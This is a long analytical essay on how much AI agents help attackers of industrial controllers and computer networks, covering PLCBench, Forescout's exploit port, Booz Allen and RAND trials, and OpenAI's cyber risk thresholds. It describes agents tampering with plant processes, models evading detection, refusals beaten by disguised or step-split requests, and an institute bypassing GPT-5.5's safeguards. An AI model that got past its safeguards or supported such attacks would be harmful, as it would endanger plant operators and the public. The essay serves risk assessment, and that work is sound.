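GPT 5.5 sustained the goal in 38 of 48 runs (79%), compared with 37 of 192 (19%) for the other four models combined. Success rates differed almost as much between controllers.

| Controller | Service found (of 60) | Data read (of 60) | Relevant value written (of 60) | Goal sustained by GPT 5.5 (of 12) | Goal sustained by the other four (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
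| Siemens | 60 | 60 | 56 | 12 | 14 |
| Schneider | 59 | 58 | 58 | 11 | 21 |
| Beckhoff | 60 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Mitsubishi | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

GPT 5.5 sustained the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value. It failed in ten runs overall, and in eight of those it never got any data out of the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. Controlling the process after a write was mainly a problem for the other models, which account for 60 of the 62 failures at that stage.

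Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 made 72 attempts on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers without reading a single value. They always found the Beckhoff service but could not establish a usable connection, and they never found the Mitsubishi service. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, but refusals can't explain much of this, because 40 of the 48 Beckhoff runs that stalled after finding the service used all 100 actions. A larger action budget might have helped. The few runs by other models that found the Mitsubishi service needed a median of 37.5 actions to do it.

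Each vendor's protocol appears on only one controller, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of the protocol from that of the device. Zhou and colleagues call these obstacles "friction" and advise against relying on them for security. GPT 5.5's results support that advice, since an obstacle that stopped three other models every time stopped GPT 5.5 in only a third of its attempts. GPT 5.5 was not OpenAI's newest model when the paper appeared, since Zhou and colleagues had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help draft it.

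*CritBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark, tested models on 81 tasks about digital electricity substations, without real hardware. The models knew the technical standards and could interpret fixed descriptions of a network, but did worse when they had to keep track of a live system over several steps. The same is roughly true of the four weaker models in PLCBench, but not of the fifth, GPT 5.5.

GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 pairings, but in only nine did it succeed in all three runs. Three runs per pairing give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one pairing. The 95% interval for GPT 5.5's overall success rate is 67% to 92%, well above the intervals for the other four models. Those four intervals overlap considerably (17% to 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro), so the order of these models could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

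### A familiar protocol and better readings

Zhou and colleagues ran two further experiments to see whether the obstacles would change under different conditions. In one, they replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that the agents always reached through Modbus TCP, a widely used protocol. The agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the real controllers, and sustained the goal in 30 of the 60.

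Replacing hardware with software seems to explain little of that improvement. On the real Schneider controller, which also uses Modbus TCP, 58 of 60 runs changed a relevant value and 32 sustained the goal, nearly the same as on the software controller. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the software runs used a different version of Kimi and a different setting of Gemini. Still, using a protocol that the models handle well seems to prevent most of the early failures but not the later ones.

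The other experiment gave agents richer readings of the process, such as intermediate temperatures, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent changes. It covered 90 runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, with every process except the single tank, and compared them with 90 matching runs from the main study. Among runs in which the agent made a relevant write, 44.2% (38 of 86) succeeded with the ordinary readings and 64.0% (57 of 89) with the richer ones. The paper describes this as an increase of about 20%, meaning percentage points; the relative increase was 45%.

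The effect on the weaker models was even larger, because the overall figure includes GPT 5.5, which succeeded in all 18 of its runs under both conditions. The other four models went from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. Access to a plant's monitoring data could therefore greatly help an attacker with a mediocre model. Zhou and colleagues recommend that operators keep detailed monitoring separate from permission to change values.

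Even the ordinary readings were a form of help, because the benchmark supplied them to every agent, whereas a real intruder would have to get them from the plant. In a side test on the software controller with the four-tank process, agents succeeded in three of 12 runs with coarse readings and in one of two runs with no readings. There were too few runs to show how much the lack of readings would hinder an intruder.

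### What the laboratory left out

The agents began with network access to a controller. That is sometimes realistic, since the US advisory on Siemens controllers reported by Infosecurity Magazine concerned exposed devices. In many plants, however, an intruder would first have to get through the office network. Tests on simulated networks, including some run by the UK government, cover more of the steps needed to reach a controller.

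Nobody was defending the controllers either, so an agent could spend dozens of actions on failed connections without being noticed, and nobody intervened when the water rose. In forty runs, the agent disturbed the process but did not sustain the goal. Those disturbances might have alerted someone in a staffed plant, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much time an operator would have had to respond.

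The simulated processes are also much simpler than a real plant. Each has one controller and at most four main quantities, and its equations leave out worn valves, noisy sensors and equipment failures. The experiment can therefore show that an agent kept a simulated tank too full for 30 seconds, but not that the agent could wreck a pump or shut down a waterworks.

### Porting an exploit between two WAGO controllers

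The agents in PLCBench used the controllers' normal functions and did not exploit any software flaw. In 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout tried to use AI for a more technical task, adapting an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from one model of WAGO controller to a similar model with the same flaw. The existing exploit let them run their own code on the first model without a password. They started with that exploit, the second model's built-in software and a physical unit.

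A researcher worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could use analysis software and test its work on the live controller. One early session produced an invalid exploit. A later one crashed the device, confirming the flaw, but getting the device to run code of the team's choosing took much longer. Claude followed false leads, and several sessions filled the model's context window before anyone had found the problem. The team switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6, told the new model to ask for help when unsure, and showed it where the flaw was.

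With more help from the researcher, Claude worked out why the code it sent to the controller never ran. It then went from a test that did nothing to two working programs in 12 minutes. Each program sent a simple network signal from the controller. The researchers then asked Claude to extend these programs into a tool for controlling the device remotely. During that attempt, one of its programs overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the controller.

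Forescout reports that the final stage of developing the exploit took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. These figures leave out the earlier work of confirming the flaw, the destroyed controller and the researcher's time. If an expert cost $100 an hour (an invented rate) and attended throughout, the labour would cost about $850, more than the model. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* nevertheless presents Forescout's figures as those for the whole exploit and calls the cost "just $535.74". The headline of Kovacs's *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (2026) gives much the same impression.

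Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit without AI, faster and more cheaply, and without losing the controller. This is the closest either experiment comes to a comparison with work done without AI, but it is a judgement, since nobody tried the task that way. It still deserves some weight because it runs against Forescout's commercial interest. The report goes on to promote the company's automated defence framework and threat-information service, which are more attractive if AI attacks seem imminent.

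Forescout's prediction that the cost and expertise required could fall substantially is harder to assess. Forescout bases it mainly on progress with ordinary software, where its researchers had access to the source code in earlier work. The WAGO experiment is one success on one target, so it can't show a trend or even a success rate.

### A test across a model factory

A newer experiment covers more of the route into a plant. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes tests that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran in an isolated laboratory. The lab had hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm, arranged in separate zones like a factory's network. The AI models reached all eight attack goals. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

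The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. That fits the PLCBench results, in which agents did not need to exploit a software flaw to cause harm, and suggests that the sort of exploit Forescout worked on is often unnecessary. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another way.

Accounts differ on how much guidance the models had. Help Net Security writes that the operators supplied the boundaries of the network's sections "and nothing else", while InfoCom's Greek report *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) says they also gave general instructions. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* lists other reasons for caution: people approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, and the firm chose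 the goals and the environment and did not name the models. Nobody has independently repeated the tests.

Eight out of eight is the number of goals reached, not a success rate. A goal that a model reaches in one attempt out of five still counts as reached if the team tries often enough. At least some of the tests evidently took more than one run, because Help Net Security mentions a setting that blocked a motor from starting "on one run". PLCBench is less like a real plant, but it is better evidence of how reliable agents are because its results include failures.

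### The missing human baseline

Vaccaro and colleagues ask that a study of uplift compare people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. PLCBench tested only the second. Forescout provides one case of an expert with AI, and in Booz Allen's experiment people supervised the models and approved their riskier steps. None of the three experiments had people attempt the same task without AI.

The size of the uplift depends almost entirely on the missing baseline, which is how often people would succeed without an agent. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs. If novices with a search engine and public libraries would succeed in 2% of one-hour attempts, reaching 79% with an agent would be an uplift of 77 percentage points. If control engineers would succeed in 70%, reaching 79% would be an uplift of 9 points. Both baselines are invented. Zhou and colleagues' reference script can't serve as a baseline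 because it already had the information that the agents had to discover.

The true figure for unaided novices is probably low, since identifying an unfamiliar industrial protocol and finding the right values within an hour takes some skill. But a novice using GPT 5.5 might still fall short of the agent's 79%, because Zhou and colleagues gave the agents network access, working agent software, sensible instructions and a precise goal known to be achievable. A novice would have to find a way into a plant and then decide which physical condition would do harm. Choosing a goal like the one for the four linked tanks takes knowledge of the process, which the experiments did not require the agents to show.

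AI is more likely to save experts time than to make them more successful. Forescout's concession suggests that on its task, with the models it used, AI may even have slowed the work. The company replies that AI could reduce the work of adapting an exploit to many related devices at once. That would be true if each session needed only occasional help, but not if it needed an expert's constant attention, and Forescout does not say how many of the hours its researcher spent helping. Help Net Security writes that a single run in the Booz Allen tests combined work that used to take several specialists and days. That may be true, but nobody timed specialists on the same equipment.

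PLCBench could probably be used for the missing comparison with few changes, because it restores the controller and the process between runs and scores the results automatically. Engineers and novices could attempt the same goals in the same hour, some with an agent and some without.

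## Trials that compare people with and without AI

The experiments on industrial controllers showed what AI agents could do, but not how often people would have succeeded without them. A randomised trial measures this by giving AI to randomly chosen participants and withholding it from the rest. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, ran such a trial on hacking for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found no clear uplift from the chatbots of 2025. Some months later, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to an AI agent, which solved each in under an hour.

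### What random assignment adds

Uplift compares a person's result with AI to the same person's result without it, and nobody can observe both on the same attempt. Researchers therefore compare groups. If people decide for themselves whether to use AI, the difference between the groups has two parts:

observed difference = uplift for AI users + (AI users' success without AI − non-users' success without AI)

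The part in brackets is selection bias. If better hackers are more likely to use AI, this bias is positive and AI looks more helpful than it is. Random assignment makes the bias zero on average. Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as a trial grows, whereas selection bias can be as large among a million people as among a hundred.

The control group also has to stay away from AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and found that this is getting harder as AI spreads into everyday software. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work, the researchers handed out laptops and phones and used firewalls to block every known AI tool, including the AI summaries on search pages. They also barred the control group from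 posting questions on forums. Without such precautions, a trial tends to underestimate uplift. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and gains as much from it as everyone else,

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

A true gain of 20 percentage points would then look like 15 if a quarter of the control group cheated.

### RAND's trial of chatbots

The RAND trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, who had eight hours for the work (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half used AI models as chatbots, and half were in control groups without AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

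The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each taking participants through an attack from start to finish.

The estimated uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 percentage points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more.

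Comparing skill levels was one of the trial's aims. But RAND's summary gives the gains of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants without confidence intervals or group sizes, and without stating whether the team had specified this particular test in advance. Such figures can be very uncertain. If, for example, each group had 39 novices, and 12 completed the chain without AI and 19 with it, the gain would be 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 39. The 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain, because it combines the errors of two such estimates.

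Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them with every task. Alternatively, few novices may have reached the later questions, which would leave little data on whether AI helped there. If the first explanation is right, AI may matter mainly because it keeps people trying when they would otherwise have given up. Murray and colleagues would count that as volume uplift, which the trial did not measure.

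Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of that half, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much commercial chatbots help with their safeguards on. An attacker using an equally capable model that never refused would probably get more help.

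### What the null result can hide

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no uplift, but it may also be compatible with a good deal of it. How much depends on the size of the trial. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

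RAND's trial had about 78 people per group. If 10% of people succeed without AI (an assumed baseline, not RAND's figure) and 27% succeed with it, then

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.197) / 0.0289 ≈ 78

A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true gain is at least about 17 percentage points. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, the trial would miss the effect 58% of the time. If novices made up half of each group, the gain among them would have to be about 25 points to have the same chance of being detected in novices alone. Many trials have less power than RAND's. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. At that size and the same baseline, the gain would have to be about 21 points.

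The harder chains present a different problem, because almost nobody in either group succeeded. If none of 78 people succeed without AI, at least six of 78 must succeed with it for a standard exact test to give a significant result. Five successes against none would count as no significant uplift, even though AI might have made a previously impossible attack possible for about one in 16 novices.

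The biology trial had the same difficulty with 153 participants. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Those percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the difference is −9 to +6 percentage points, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate or reduced it to almost zero.

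At the assumed 10% baseline, RAND's trial would almost certainly have detected a rise to 50%, the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. Given the null result, the chatbots of mid-2025 probably did not greatly improve novices' chances on a task that some of them can already do.

Null results about AI also go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the biology trial and found that the 2025 models had often given participants incorrect advice. In the examples they show, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for assembling them, while a 2026 model gets both right. They compared only the advice and did not test how people following it performed, so a new trial could still find no uplift. But it would be unwise to assume that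 result from a trial in which the advice was often wrong.

### The same challenges for an agent

RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026, a month after the trial. The researchers gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, the coding agent that Forescout also used, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model usage cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

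They conclude that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive capability far more widely available than the models of 2025 did, and that anyone able to install Claude Code can now solve challenges that both novices and technical users had failed. This is better evidence of uplift than most agent tests provide in one respect, because RAND had already measured how people without AI did on the same tasks. The agent also solved the harder chains, where those people's success rate was close to zero.

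But the two sets of results do not come from one randomised comparison. In the follow-up, the models were newer, an agent carried out the work instead of advising a person, and the people in charge were RAND researchers who knew the challenges, not novices who had never seen them. A researcher can tell a frozen process from a slow one and knows that a solution exists. A novice might stop the agent too early, or believe it when it wrongly reports success. These seem like smaller obstacles than learning to hack, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help people install the agent. Still, the follow-up included no novices, so its claim about them is an inference, although a plausible one.

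The follow-up is also a slightly weaker test because at least one solution was not wholly the model's own work. The researchers saw the model use progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. They warn that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. PLCBench avoids this carryover between runs by restoring the target before each one.

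### Chatting with a model and delegating to an agent

In RAND's trial, the human participants with AI access received advice from a chatbot. They had to know what to ask, run the suggested commands themselves, recognise whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, describe it to the chatbot. An agent does all of this itself, and the person supplies a goal and some supervision.

A fairly modest difference in success rate at each step can become a large one over a long attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has ten steps and a novice with a chatbot gets each one right 80% of the time. The novice completes the attack 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time.

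Novices may also get less from a chatbot because they ask worse questions. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of 41 people at a live hacking contest, more expert participants put more technical detail in their prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Prompt quality probably matters less with an agent, which can look at the target system and collect the missing detail itself. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) examines how an agent framework affects a novice's entry into such contests. Because it is a case study, it can describe how a beginner delegates work but can't measure how much the agent helps.

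RAND's null result for chatbots is therefore a poor guide to uplift from agents, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the improvement came from delegation. The 2026 models might also have been much better chatbots, and the 2025 models might have done better as agents. A trial could separate the effect of delegation from that of newer models by randomly assigning novices to a chatbot, an agent running on the same model, or neither. It would also show how often novices manage to supervise an agent.

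Agents have since solved harder problems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no staff to respond to alarms. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a skilled human team might also have got in.

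### Teams that chose their own tools

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online competition in November 2025, had far more participants than RAND's trial, but teams chose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for the 958 human-only teams and 120 human-supervised AI-agent teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, and 1.69 times among the top 5%.

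Chance can't explain a gap of 27 percentage points between groups this large, but selection could. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI makes no difference, and that 85% of experienced teams and 25% of casual teams solve at least one challenge. If 80% of the AI teams and 35% of the human-only teams are experienced, the two groups will score exactly 73% and 46%. Setting up an agent for a competition takes some effort, so the AI teams may well have been keener or more skilled than average.

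A later competition showed a similar pattern. Hack The Box, the company that hosted NeuroGrid, runs an annual contest for security teams, and ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) reports that 68% of the top 25 teams in 2026 had an AI agent. Agents made up only 2.7% of registered accounts, and Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports 93 agents across 54 teams. AI may have improved the top teams' results, or strong teams may have adopted it sooner. Hack The Box states that the findings do not establish that AI caused better performance.

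The narrowing advantage at the top of NeuroGrid is also hard to interpret. The top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams, and the more challenges the best human-only teams solve, the less room an AI team has to beat them. If a human-only team solves 24 of the 36 challenges, an AI team can solve at most 1.5 times as many. The result therefore doesn't establish that experts gain less from AI, though they may. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its title from the comparison between the best human-only team, which solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team, which solved 32. That comparison covers one exceptional team on each side, and the agents are now about a year old.

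ITPro reports that teams with AI were three to four times faster, but this probably applies to the strongest teams. Help Net Security reports that among all teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI were slightly slower on average. Both could be true if AI helped weak teams slowly finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

### Novices and experts reading compiled programs

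*Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper by Basque, Doria and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, reports a study of reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a compiled program does without its source code. The study is much smaller than NeuroGrid but better designed. In it, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with a language model's help on one, chosen at random, and without it on the other. Because everyone worked under both conditions, it is less likely that one condition got the more skilled people.

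With the model's help, novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, to roughly the level of the experts. Experts gained little. Everyone could analyse well-known algorithms faster, by a factor of up to 2.4. (The paper's introduction calls this a 238% decrease in analysis time, which is impossible, since a decrease of 100% would already mean no time at all.)

EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, reports that the model's help also slowed some participants down. In about a fifth of sessions, its suggestions led them to follow false leads, such as flaws that did not exist, and they then spent up to twice as long on the problem. Experts were among the worst affected. EURECOM compares this with a trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools from early 2025.

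The novices' gain looks much larger than anything in RAND's trial, but the two trials measured different things. Basque and colleagues graded how well people understood a program, so partial progress counted. RAND's main outcome was whether people completed an entire attack, so someone who understood twice as much but missed the last step still failed. The novices were also different, because Basque and colleagues recruited mainly people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken malware analysis courses. They were beginners in a specialised profession, and probably much more capable than the script kiddies in Che and colleagues' study.

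Some of the study's advice on how to use the models rests on weaker evidence than its main result. Participants who asked for a summary when they first opened a function understood 63% more than those who asked late or repeatedly. But participants chose when to ask, so selection could explain this difference too. Those who asked repeatedly may have done so because they were stuck.

Triton's developers needed reverse engineering to learn how their target's safety controllers communicated. If a model lets a beginner understand unfamiliar code nearly as fast as an expert, it could shorten that stage of an attack. But Basque and colleagues used two exercise programs built to resemble real software, and participants could only read the code, not run it. Learning a proprietary controller protocol also involves testing guesses on the equipment.

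Going by the descriptions from RAND, Hack The Box and Basque's team, none of these comparisons measured how well people write malware or attack PLCs with and without AI. RAND's tasks are closest to the earlier part of an industrial attack, when an intruder breaks into ordinary computers on the way to the controllers. Agents probably give novices substantial uplift there, at least against vulnerable systems that nobody is monitoring. It is uncertain whether that uplift extends to attacking the controllers, because RAND's challenges had no physical process that participants needed to understand.

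## How laboratories and governments judge the risk

Randomised trials like RAND's take months, and AI companies can't wait that long before each release. They mostly test what a model can do by itself and then estimate how much it would help an attacker. Government institutes that advise on the risk use much the same method.

### From a test score to a judgement

Assessors start by measuring the model with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses to carry out attacks scores low however capable it is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available agent software. OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. Even at this stage, assessors have to use their judgment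 to decide how much higher the true ability might be.

The assessor then considers who could use this ability, what they could do without it, and how many of them the safeguards would stop. Let p_AI be an attacker's chance of success with the unrestricted model, p₀ the chance with baseline tools, and b the share of attackers who get no useful help because of safeguards and access limits. Then

remaining uplift = (1 − b) × (p_AI − p₀)

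If p_AI is 25%, p₀ is 5% and b is 90% (all invented values), the remaining uplift is 2 percentage points. Capability tests help to estimate p_AI, at least for the tasks they include. Assessors usually rely on expert opinion to estimate p₀. To estimate b, they rely on testers who try to defeat the safeguards. These testers may be more or less persistent than real attackers.

OpenAI makes its decisions by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", without putting numbers on the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not define "sufficiently".

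The estimated increase in risk also depends on the baseline. The framework covers only harms that people could not cause with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. When the advisory group judges a release, however, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. Suppose one of those models already gives the attacker in the example a 20% chance. The new model then adds 20 percentage points compared with the tools of 2021, but only 5 compared with what attackers have today. The smaller figure is the better guide to the effect of one release. But if every company used only that figure, each increase could look acceptable even though together they added up to a large one.

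### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Under the framework, a model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws (those the software's maker doesn't yet know about) and write working exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

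A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

Both cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, without specifying a type of attacker. The High threshold for biological weapons is closer to a definition of uplift, because it covers the help a model gives novices beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk partly in terms of lower barriers for attackers, which resembles Murray and colleagues' volume uplift. But a benchmark can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack.

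The wording also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said High includes models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, which is a much lower bar than automating the whole operation.

The thresholds are also meant for disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that overflowed a tank or stopped one factory would fall far short of that, so a High or Critical rating doesn't measure how likely smaller attacks like these are.

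### A precautionary rating for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High. According to VentureBeat, the company had tested it with capture-the-flag challenges, a benchmark called CVE-Bench, and a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks).

In February 2026, the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less cautious in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the first model that "hits 'high'".

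The system card's version is a statement about uncertainty, and it can justify safeguards even if the model probably falls short. If there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous enough to cause $1 billion of damage that safeguards would prevent (both figures are invented), spending up to $100 million on them is worthwhile. But a precautionary rating is poor evidence that the model can automate attacks.

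### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI applied the same caution at the higher threshold, Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later.

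The most direct evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from two long experiments, one on a widely used browser and one on the core of an operating system. Experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, although that copy turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found new flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

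Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of them. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it discovered during the test.

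OpenAI also hired an outside security company, Irregular, which published its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table combines these results with those from two of OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of 262 compiled programs, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking 22 pieces of software like those that isolate OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | 10 | 1 |
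| 226 attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 | 34 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | Irregular | 59% | 27% |
| Avoiding detection, average success | Irregular | 52% | 51% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI describes its browser and operating system as hardened, so the two companies may be using the word differently. It is also debatable whether one browser, one operating system and Irregular's successes amount to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's decision seems to me a reasonable precaution, but Astra's ability to avoid detection had barely changed, and the evidence that it can attack a well-defended organisation is much weaker than the evidence that it can find flaws.

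### What the tests cover on malware and industrial systems

The reverse-engineering benchmark is the most relevant of these tests to malware and controllers. Its programs include network protocols, firmware (the built-in software of devices) and malware that the model has to help clean up. A model this good at reverse engineering could probably have saved Triton's developers some time. However, the 262 programs are versions of only 19 originals, so the effective sample is closer to 19 if versions of the same program are about equally hard.

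OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophic scenarios, along with a self-spreading exploit and a major intrusion into the financial system. For each scenario, it considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. This is a question about uplift, but the card's cyber tests have no comparison group of people working without the model. None of the tests measures how well Astra writes malware for an attacker or gives a result for an industrial controller.

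The missing comparison matters a great deal for industrial targets. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that intruders who reach machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. A model that can find a zero-day in a browser may help an intruder get into a plant's office network, but that ability is weak evidence that the model could identify which valve to close.

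### What safeguards and access limits remove

Access rules can greatly change what a model will do. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders fewer restrictions. Astra completed 92% of requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw when used through the programme, compared with 2.4% without it.

An attacker would probably disguise the request. In OpenAI's tests of disguised requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate monitoring software and bans accounts, so this figure isn't an estimate of b. Still, a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledges that a user could also divide harmful work into steps that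 each look acceptable.

The UK AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, on every malicious cyber request in the test, using a method that The Decoder reports took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked. For Astra, OpenAI keeps part of its safeguards report private because the details might help attackers. That is sensible, but it makes the claims about Astra's safeguards harder for outsiders to check than the claims about its ability.

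Anthropic relied more heavily than OpenAI on limiting access. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. It gave the model to only a small group. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to ordinary ChatGPT users, although the two models scored similarly on a range of cyber benchmarks.

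The similar benchmark scores could mean that Anthropic was exaggerating, as Epoch AI reports some sceptics believe, but they could equally mean that OpenAI was too relaxed. The companies may also have differed in how confident they were in their safeguards, which the scores don't measure.

### The UK's simulated networks

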